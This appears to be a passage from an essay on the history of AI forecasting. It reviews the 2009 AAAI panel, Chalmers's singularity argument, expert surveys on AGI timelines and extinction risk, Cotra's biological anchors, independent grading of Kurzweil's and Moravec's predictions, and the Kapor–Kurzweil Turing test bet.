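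The place was partly symbolic, because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, stressed that the biologists had faced an emergency, while AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought the urgency came from outsiders, and mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it. The panel also met because society was relying more on automation and AI methods were spreading to people outside the research community.

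The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. Its recommendations were:

1. Study how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, so as to minimise unexpected outcomes.
2. Define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely its different versions are.
3. Tell the public that radical outcomes are unlikely, and why scientists feel comfortable.
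4. Work on nearer problems, including privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, malicious software that learns, legal liability, and machines that display feelings they don't have.

The second and third are hard to reconcile. If nobody had yet defined an intelligence explosion well enough to estimate its likelihood, the panel had little basis for telling the public that one was unlikely. Its interim report gives the members' opinion but no argument for it. The first recommendation and most of the fourth have aged very well and describe much of what AI safety researchers now do.

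*Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides by Selman from about five years later, reported that a good fraction of AI researchers now saw progress accelerating dramatically, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Selman counted deep learning as evidence for Moravec's "hardware hypothesis", because its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He added that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. So the panel's members had turned out to be wrong about the pace of their own field within a few years, which should lower confidence in forecasts that rest only on expertise.

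### The Summits and Chalmers's argument

While the AAAI panel was trying to calm the public, the Singularity Institute was hosting its Singularity Summits, a series that began at Stanford in 2006. The speakers were not all believers. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit* reported that Brooks opened the second one. There he asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected properties emerging in its network, and Norvig said it had not. Minsky and Vinge spoke in 2008, as did Zorpette, a few months after his editorial. By October 2009, according to Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, more than 800 people were attending in New York at $498 for a weekend ticket. Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found, took over the Summits in 2012.

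One of the speakers in New York was David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness. In 2010 he published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and it did more than the Summits to make the subject respectable among academics. Chalmers used three levels: AI, which is at least as intelligent as a typical person; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person; and AI++, which is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His main argument was:

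1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, ban or lack of interest gets in the way. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is compatible with almost every date predicted in this history. Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

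He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. For the second, he needed AI to come from an *extendible* method, one that people can improve to get better results. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because nobody can steadily improve the method. Programming and machine learning are extendible, but copying a brain exactly might not be, unless somebody could also run the copy faster or understand how to alter it.

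The third premise, Good's feedback loop, depends on an assumption Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, the machine 25 generations later is more than ten times as capable as the first. The thesis rules out the shrinking gains that could limit Good's explosion. Chalmers did not prove it, but he identified it as the claim that critics like Hanson or Walsh have to dispute. He considered "motivational" defeaters the most serious obstacle, since people or machines might be able to build AI++ but choose not to.

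### What the surveys asked

Meanwhile, the surveys were getting larger, though the first of the new series had only 21 respondents. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel handed out paper forms at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI-09), and respondents gave their names. The median respondent gave a machine an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel prize by 2045. The respondents presumably already thought general intelligence could be built, since they were attending a conference on building it.

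Müller and Bostrom tried to reach a wider range of people in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the words "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", and asked about a machine able to do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of it, assuming no major disruption to science. The overall medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075, but the four groups differed:

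| Group | Replies | Even chance by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that level | Chance that the long-run effect is bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on general AI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 21% |

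The last column gives means and the two before it give medians. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while the largest group came from the conferences on general AI. The table supports this objection, since the leading authors' date is ten years later than the overall median. Non-response may also matter. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 others who had not replied and got three answers, too few to settle whether non-response affected the results.

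In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a member of the AAAI panel, asked 193 of the society's elected fellows when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and the rest said never. Etzioni concluded that the experts were not worried. But a researcher who expected human-level AI in 2050 and superintelligence some decades later would have chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's results barely conflict with those of Müller and Bostrom.

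AI Impacts ran the largest series of surveys, writing to everyone who had published at leading conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), on the first survey, asked when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much stricter test than Müller and Bostrom's. The survey team turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50 per cent, so the headline date is not the median person's answer.

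| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 21 | Unknown | 2040 | 31 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | About 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |

The distances in the last column range from 24 to 45 years, so they don't closely fit Charles Platt's joke that AI is always thirty years away. The date in the AI Impacts surveys hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, and a separate survey in late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also found an even chance by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) then reported that the date had moved 13 years earlier in a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey covered more conferences but asked the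 same question, so most of the shift probably reflects a change of opinion.

Changes in question wording have shifted forecasts just as much. Some respondents gave a year for each probability, while others gave a probability for each of several years, which yields later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates such framing effects at 10 to 15 years.

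The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations was larger. In 2023 researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the time it takes to deploy a technology. That can't be the whole explanation, because the question was about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view, and that the word "occupation" made them think of harder cases.

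The answers about extinction are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 per cent when the stated cause was AI and 10 per cent when it was people's inability to control AI, although the second is only one way for the first to happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a more extreme case from another survey. Respondents gave a median chance of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 when asked for a percentage, but about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when asked for odds in the form "one in X" and shown examples of rare events.

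Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76 per cent of 475 researchers in an AAAI survey of March 2025 thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is McCarthy's old view that the field needs new ideas. It doesn't imply a date for AGI, because someone might have those ideas as soon as next year.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers collected in April and May 2026 from AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and people with good forecasting records. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring a machine to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. But *AI wasn’t overhyped.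 Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that the most accurate general forecasters had underestimated it by more, which is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late.

### Biological anchors

The surveys recorded dates without the reasoning behind them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to derive one. Her report rebuilt Moravec's hardware argument around a different quantity. Moravec had asked when people could afford a computer fast enough to *run* a mind, and Cotra asked when a developer could afford to *train* one. Her target was "transformative AI", software that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation goes like this:

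1. The brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's estimate.
2. Several comparisons with biology, the "anchors", suggest how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. At the low end is everything one brain computes while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that makes 10²⁴. At the high end is everything that all nervous systems have computed in the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. In between are estimates based on the size of the genome and on how much data a neural network as large as a brain would need.
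3. Each anchor gets a weight according to how plausible it seems.
4. Better algorithms reduce the requirement every year, while cheaper hardware and bigger budgets increase what developers can afford. The date is when the two meet.

Cotra estimated an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Her anchors for the computation needed to train it differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings, so the date depends heavily on the weights she gave them, which she chose by judgement. She was open about this, and her wide range conveys the uncertainty better than a single figure for the brain would.

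Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 with the essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no use for estimating the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the amount of computing required depends on the method, which nobody knows until somebody finds it. He also noted that 2050 was thirty years after the report, which fit Platt's joke. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did but declined to name a year.

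Yudkowsky presented Moravec as the first person misled by the trick, with a forecast of strong AI for about 2010. This is the common misreading of *Mind Children*, which gave that date only for hardware, but Yudkowsky's objection to the method doesn't depend on the misreading.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful as rough bounds than as a prediction. He reasoned that if trial and error on the scale of evolution was enough to produce human intelligence once, a developer with that much computation would probably succeed, and better methods could only make this happen sooner. The bound is reasonable, but so high that it rules out very little. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reviewed the dispute in his 2022 post "Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work".

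Training the largest models now takes more than the 10²⁴ operations of the lowest anchor, but far less than most of the others require. These models already do much of the work of programmers and mathematicians, which suggests that Cotra gave too much weight to the higher anchors. She moved her median to 2040 in 2022. But she was right to count the computation used in training, which Moravec had mostly left out.

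### How concern became respectable

When the AAAI panel met in 2009, its members thought warnings about AI came from outside the field and were overblown. In May 2014 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, joined Stephen Hawking and two other physicists in warning that success in creating AI might be the last big event in human history. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. The same year, Horvitz started a One Hundred Year Study of AI at Stanford, which he traced back to his AAAI panel (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*).

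In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, gathered researchers in Puerto Rico. Thousands of people then signed its open letter, which called for research to keep AI beneficial and did not mention a singularity. The research priorities it recommended included verifying how systems behave, which the sceptical panel had also recommended. Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar, where participants drew up 23 principles, including one on the risks of systems that improve themselves.

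Researchers' tone became much more urgent in 2023. In March an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month he, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

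Researchers' private estimates may have changed less than their public statements. In 1972 about half of those who answered Michie's question thought the risk of a takeover was more than negligible. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 per cent on average, when few of them would have said so in public.

Many researchers remained unconcerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those who knew least about AI safety worried least about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them. A single survey cannot establish which explanation is right. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new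 survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

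## Scoring the dated predictions

Many of the dates that Moravec and Kurzweil gave have passed, so anyone can compare their forecasts with what happened, but judges may disagree about what counts as a hit. If a forecaster writes that a device will be "common" by 2009, one judge may require it to be in most homes, while another may require only that shops sell it. Judges also have to decide whether a device that arrives in 2011 counts, and whether a sentence with four claims is one prediction or four. A forecaster who predicts faster chips separately for laptops, phones and supercomputers can score three hits for essentially one guess. A high score also means little if most people would have predicted the same things at the time.

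### Kurzweil's marks for himself

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108, of which 102 were right or would be within a few years, or 94.4 per cent. That October, Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 instead and graded them one by one:

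| Grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

Kurzweil's well-known figure of 86 per cent is the sum of the first two rows. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He thought this fair because the book made its predictions by decade, and because his critics usually said he was wrong by decades or centuries. His example was the bet with Kapor on the Turing test. In a film Kurzweil was making, a computer character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil asked whose vision of the future would have been correct.

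That is a reasonable defence of a forecast made thirty years ahead. It is weaker for a ten-year forecast about portable computers, because nearly everyone expected them to shrink and the forecast added little beyond the timing. Kurzweil had also predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second by 2009. The fastest machine of late 2010 was nearly eight times slower, and IBM delivered one with the required speed in 2012. One critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. Both can be true, because when computer speed grows exponentially, a forecast that is three years early is also several times too high for its target date.

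But near misses contribute only eight percentage points to his score. Without them he would still have 78 per cent, far more than any independent judge has given him. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from how people interpret the predictions.

### What the words meant

John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, thought that the wording of many of Kurzweil's predictions left loopholes, as he wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. For example, Kurzweil said at a conference in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant that smaller devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, it was already happening when he spoke, because the BlackBerry smartphone had been on sale for three years.

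Rennie also questioned the originality of Kurzweil's predictions. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks every day. The French government had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, and by 1987 almost three million were in use for tasks such as looking up phone numbers and talking to strangers, so Kurzweil did not invent the idea. But Rennie took the French figure from a newspaper article that called the same vision "illusory" in the United States, where online services were struggling. Their success there was less obvious than Rennie made it sound.

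Kurzweil complained that critics picked out a few failures and ignored the rest. One critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, out of well over a hundred. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, avoided this problem by choosing ten predictions at random. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. Two predictions from his sample and one that Rennie discussed show where the judges disagree.

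Kurzweil wrote that "cables are disappearing". He marked this correct because he had not written that they had already gone. Armstrong, whose office was full of cables, settled on "weakly true". Another reader went through the components Kurzweil had named and found him clearly right only about microphones, since displays and most keyboards, mice and printers still used cables.

The prediction that "the majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition" is much less ambiguous. Kurzweil marked it partially correct, arguing that dictation apps had become popular on phones in December 2009, though he conceded that they did not produce the majority of text. Armstrong was right to mark it false, because "majority" leaves very little room for interpretation.

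Kurzweil had also expected computers to be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings". He marked this correct, citing music players clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Rennie was willing to count phones and music players as jewellery for the sake of argument, but pointed out that Kurzweil had also predicted that the typical person would have at least a dozen computers, all networked together. The jacket is also a poor example, because gadgets carried in its pockets are not embedded in it.

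The judges sometimes disagreed about facts as well. Kurzweil insisted that manufacturers commonly used three-dimensional chips in 2009, while Rennie called them a niche product. Kurzweil himself quoted a forecast that one important type would have only 6 per cent of the chip market by 2015.

### The volunteers and Dan Luu

After grading his sample, Armstrong divided the whole chapter into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 per cent of the statements they assessed as true or weakly true and 46 per cent as false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, rating 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false. Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and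 ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included the book among its case studies.

The volunteers' figures depend partly on how Armstrong divided the text. Kurzweil had written, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel. Local roads, though ..." One volunteer marked the first sentence false and the second true, then wondered why the second should earn a point. Together they score 50 per cent, although nobody had built the road system they describe. The division could also lower Kurzweil's score, because one mistaken assumption might make several later statements false.

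Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, but he had no way to calculate what chance would be. A fair baseline would be what other people expected in 1999. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions he agreed with. A few hundred copies marked this way would be a better measure of Kurzweil's skill than another round of grading.

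In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. About 24 per cent of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true" and 65 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", with "false" alone making up half of the total. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, which they rated false. All five were about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and a convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available. The statement with the best score was "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue." The second best was a more impressive forecast that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

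Some readers suggested that Kurzweil was right but about ten years early. This fits many of his software predictions. Speech recognition and translation on phones, for example, became good enough for everyday conversation shortly before 2020. The suggestion does not fit his prediction that carbon nanotubes would replace silicon in chips, which was far from coming true. The year of grading can also affect the score for reasons unrelated to technological progress. Most teaching and most meetings were not remote in 2019, but in 2020 the pandemic made both predictions true for a while. A judge who waited a year would have marked both correct, although Kurzweil had not foreseen the pandemic.

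The lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022. Luu found 7 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions accurate, using a list from Wikipedia which an admirer had cited in support of the 86 per cent. The list covers several books, so this figure is not directly comparable with the volunteers' scores. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong.

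| Judge | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not stated |

(The remaining predictions were partly right or too unclear to grade. In the first row, "wrong" includes two that Kurzweil thought were ten years off.)

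Luu's explanation for the failures is more useful than his percentage. He thought Kurzweil applied exponential growth to almost everything and overstated the evidence to fit. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that the annual gain would exceed a year within ten years. Luu put the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence about how long people in the richest countries can live.

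Luu also looked at people with better records, including the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's extravagant claims. That takes good judgement, but someone who followed only Caplan's bets would rarely hear about a large change before it happened. Kurzweil tried to describe such changes in detail, so it is fair to expect him to be wrong more often, but that does not excuse his claim to have been right 86 per cent of the time.

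### Moravec's computers

Moravec's hardware forecasts are much easier to score, because each specifies a speed, a price and a date.

| Forecast made | Target | Due | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 1 trillion ops for $1 million | About 1986 | By 2004 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion ops for $10 million | Before 2010 | 2004 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion ops for $1,000 | By 2030 | 2017 |
| 1998–99 | 100 trillion ops for $1,000 | Between 2020 and 2030 | 2025 |

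Virginia Tech's 2004 cluster is enough to score the first two rows. It delivered well over a trillion operations per second for each million dollars it cost. Moravec's first forecast was therefore nearly two decades too early, and his second was comfortably met.

The price and speed of graphics cards settle the other two. In 2017 Nvidia sold a $699 card that performed about 11 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second. The RTX 5090, launched in January 2025, performs about 105 trillion. Its list price was $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, not including the computer it needs. Kurzweil's recent figure for computation per dollar gives nearly the same result.

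The answer changes if one counts the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use, because a $699 graphics card passed 100 trillion of those operations a second in 2020. Moravec, however, rated computers by the general-purpose instructions they could execute, and an ordinary desktop processor still executes fewer than a trillion a second. Graphics cards are nevertheless a fair test of his forecast. He based his estimate on the retina, which repeats a few simple operations across a whole image, and graphics chips do that kind of work well.

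Computing power per dollar rose unevenly to Moravec's target. In 2009 the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall wrote in Foresight Institute's *HEPP* that graphics chips offered a couple of trillion operations a second for about $500. Two years earlier he had expected a $1,000 machine on Moravec's scale in about 2020, and he now thought a hobbyist could nearly build one. But the jump was a one-time gain from programmers learning to use graphics chips for other work. Over the next sixteen years, the amount of the same arithmetic that a dollar bought grew about thirteenfold, doubling roughly every four years. The jump and the slower growth that followed happened to average out close to Moravec's curve.

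### Moravec's robots

Moravec's predictions about robots have fared much worse than his predictions about computers. He expected the first generation of robots, able to do almost any simple chore, by 2010. By then shops sold vacuum cleaners that could map a room, much as he had predicted at Stanford, but nobody sold a robot that could also load a dishwasher and fold the laundry. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid, with remote human operators to guide it through chores it had not learned. Even if that counts as a first-generation robot, it came about fifteen years late.

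Moravec predicted the later robot generations' methods better than the robots themselves. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube by combining trial and error with rehearsal in simulation, the methods he had forecast for the 2010s and 2020s. He expected robots to reason only in the 2030s, but reasoning arrived first in programs without bodies. He also expected sales of each generation of robots to pay for the next, whereas video game players paid for much of the development of the chips that AI now uses.

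Moravec modelled his third generation of robots on the monkey, which allows a direct test of the hardware argument. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a computer for robots that roughly matches his figure for a monkey's brain, but no robot using one climbs, forages and handles unfamiliar objects as well as a monkey. Either his estimate for the monkey is too low or the robots lack suitable software and bodies. In either case, people could not predict when such a robot would work from the date its computer would become affordable.

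The argument has not failed outright. Moravec always allowed time for the software, and by his own test he can be proved wrong only after robots' computers match the whole human brain. Cheap computers reached his figure for speed only in 2025, and they still have far too little memory. The RTX 5090 holds 32 billion bytes, and he thought human know-how needed trillions.

### Twenty years away

Two popular jokes about AI forecasts are that human-level AI is always twenty years away and that forecasters expect it just in time to save their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested both in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong assigned each of these a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

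Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. A possible cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their current job. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave very similar timelines, and that 15 failed predictions looked much like the rest. They concluded that expertise added nothing and that recent forecasts probably shared the faults of the old ones.

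The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data had no column for expertise. The two researchers had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Moravec, Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison, which helps explain why the sides looked alike. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

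| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Some clustering is to be expected. If predicted dates thinned out at a steady rate with distance, and half were more than 30 years away, about 23 per cent would fall between 10 and 25 years ahead. The figure for ordinary AI researchers is close to that. The excess comes from futurists and people working on general intelligence, and both groups are small. The joke is therefore partly true, but mainly of the people most committed to the idea.

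AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. If people in every decade make equal numbers of predictions that AI will arrive in ten, twenty and thirty years, then after fifteen years only the ten-year predictions from the first decade have failed. Failed predictions therefore have shorter timelines than average even if people's forecasting habits haven't changed, so comparing them with the whole collection reveals little about whether today's forecasts are any good.

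AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* allows a direct comparison of old and new predictions. It contains 65 predictions, after AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and added some missing ones. Predictions made before 2000 put AI about as far ahead as later ones did, although the six from before 1980 were more optimistic, all giving less than thirty years. The similarity between predictions from before and after 2000 is only mild evidence that forecasters were not learning much, because someone who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely in any year can reasonably give the same wait in 1990 and 2010. The dataset also consists mostly of public statements, which tend to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

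Kurzweil is an exception to the first joke, because his date has stayed fixed while the wait has shrunk from thirty years to three.

### Just in time

For a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab collected public predictions of mind uploading and compared each date with the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the two matched in every case. Maes did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly later gathered a new set for *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium and named partly after the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same tendency. Kelly proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. His evidence was weak, since only half of his cases fitted the law even if every forecaster lived to 100.

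The larger collection gives the law little support. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This test is stricter than Kelly's claim, which allows any date before death. But when Sotala took one prediction from each person and assumed a lifespan of 80 years, only 19 of the 46 people had predicted AI within their own lifetimes.

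If people placed AI near the end of their own lives, a forecaster of seventy would predict a much shorter wait than one of thirty. But AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

The law may still hold for uploading, which Maes originally studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading might save a forecaster from death directly, whereas human-level AI by itself would not, so wishful thinking should have more influence on dates for uploading. Nobody has repeated her comparison with data that others can check. Vinge died in 2024 at 79, six years before the end of his forecast window. Kurzweil will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so whether he lives to see the Singularity he predicted may depend on his medical forecasts coming true.

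## The open dates and the AI systems of 2022 to 2026

Three of the best-known dates are still ahead. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and Vinge's forecast period runs to the end of 2030. Kurzweil kept both of his dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to his 2005 book. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report, he still held to 2029 that September.

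In the sequel, Kurzweil lowered an estimate behind his dates, putting the brain's likely maximum speed at 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a hundredth of his 2005 figure and the same as Moravec's in 1998. If computing per dollar doubles every nineteen months, hardware reaches the lower target about ten years sooner, which makes up for a good deal of slow progress.

In a June 2024 interview with *The Guardian*, he defined human-level AI as matching the most skilled people in a given field, and expected machines to do so in most respects by 2029. He allowed a few more years for skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. That standard is much higher than a typical person's ability, but the extra years make the deadline less firm.

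### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil also has a bet with Mitchell Kapor on the 2029 date. In 2002 the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, made it the first in its Long Bets series. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stake at $20,000. If a computer has passed the Turing test by 2029, the money goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. Otherwise it goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that Kapor co-founded.

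Kapor argued that people learn mostly by living in a body, and that reading only supplements this. Much of what they know about moving, perceiving and feeling is tacit, so nobody has written it down. Kurzweil expected a machine to acquire human knowledge by reading, but Kapor thought this would fail because the most important knowledge was not in books. Kurzweil relied on his usual two trends, cheaper computing and the reverse-engineering of the brain.

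The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out in full, are strict:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people standing in for them, sit on a committee with a third member who holds a middle position.
2. The committee chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. The computer is the fourth candidate.
3. Each judge interviews each candidate by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent life stories.
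4. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
5. The computer passes if at least two judges label it human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

A session consists of at least three such trials. Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation can call a session early, but a committee member who does so has to find the money for it. The final session is due in 2029.

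If the judges could not tell the machine from a person at all, and so ranked the candidates at random, the machine would still fail the ranking by chance in somewhat less than half of the trials. The rules don't say how many trials it has to pass. If the committee required it to pass all three, even a machine that imitated a person perfectly would probably lose.

Kurzweil has already rejected one claim that would have supported his forecast of a machine passing the Turing test. In June 2014 Kevin Warwick announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test at an event his university organised. The chatbot posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute chats. Kurzweil published a transcript of his own conversation with it to show how poor it was. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected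 a long period of dubious claims like this one.

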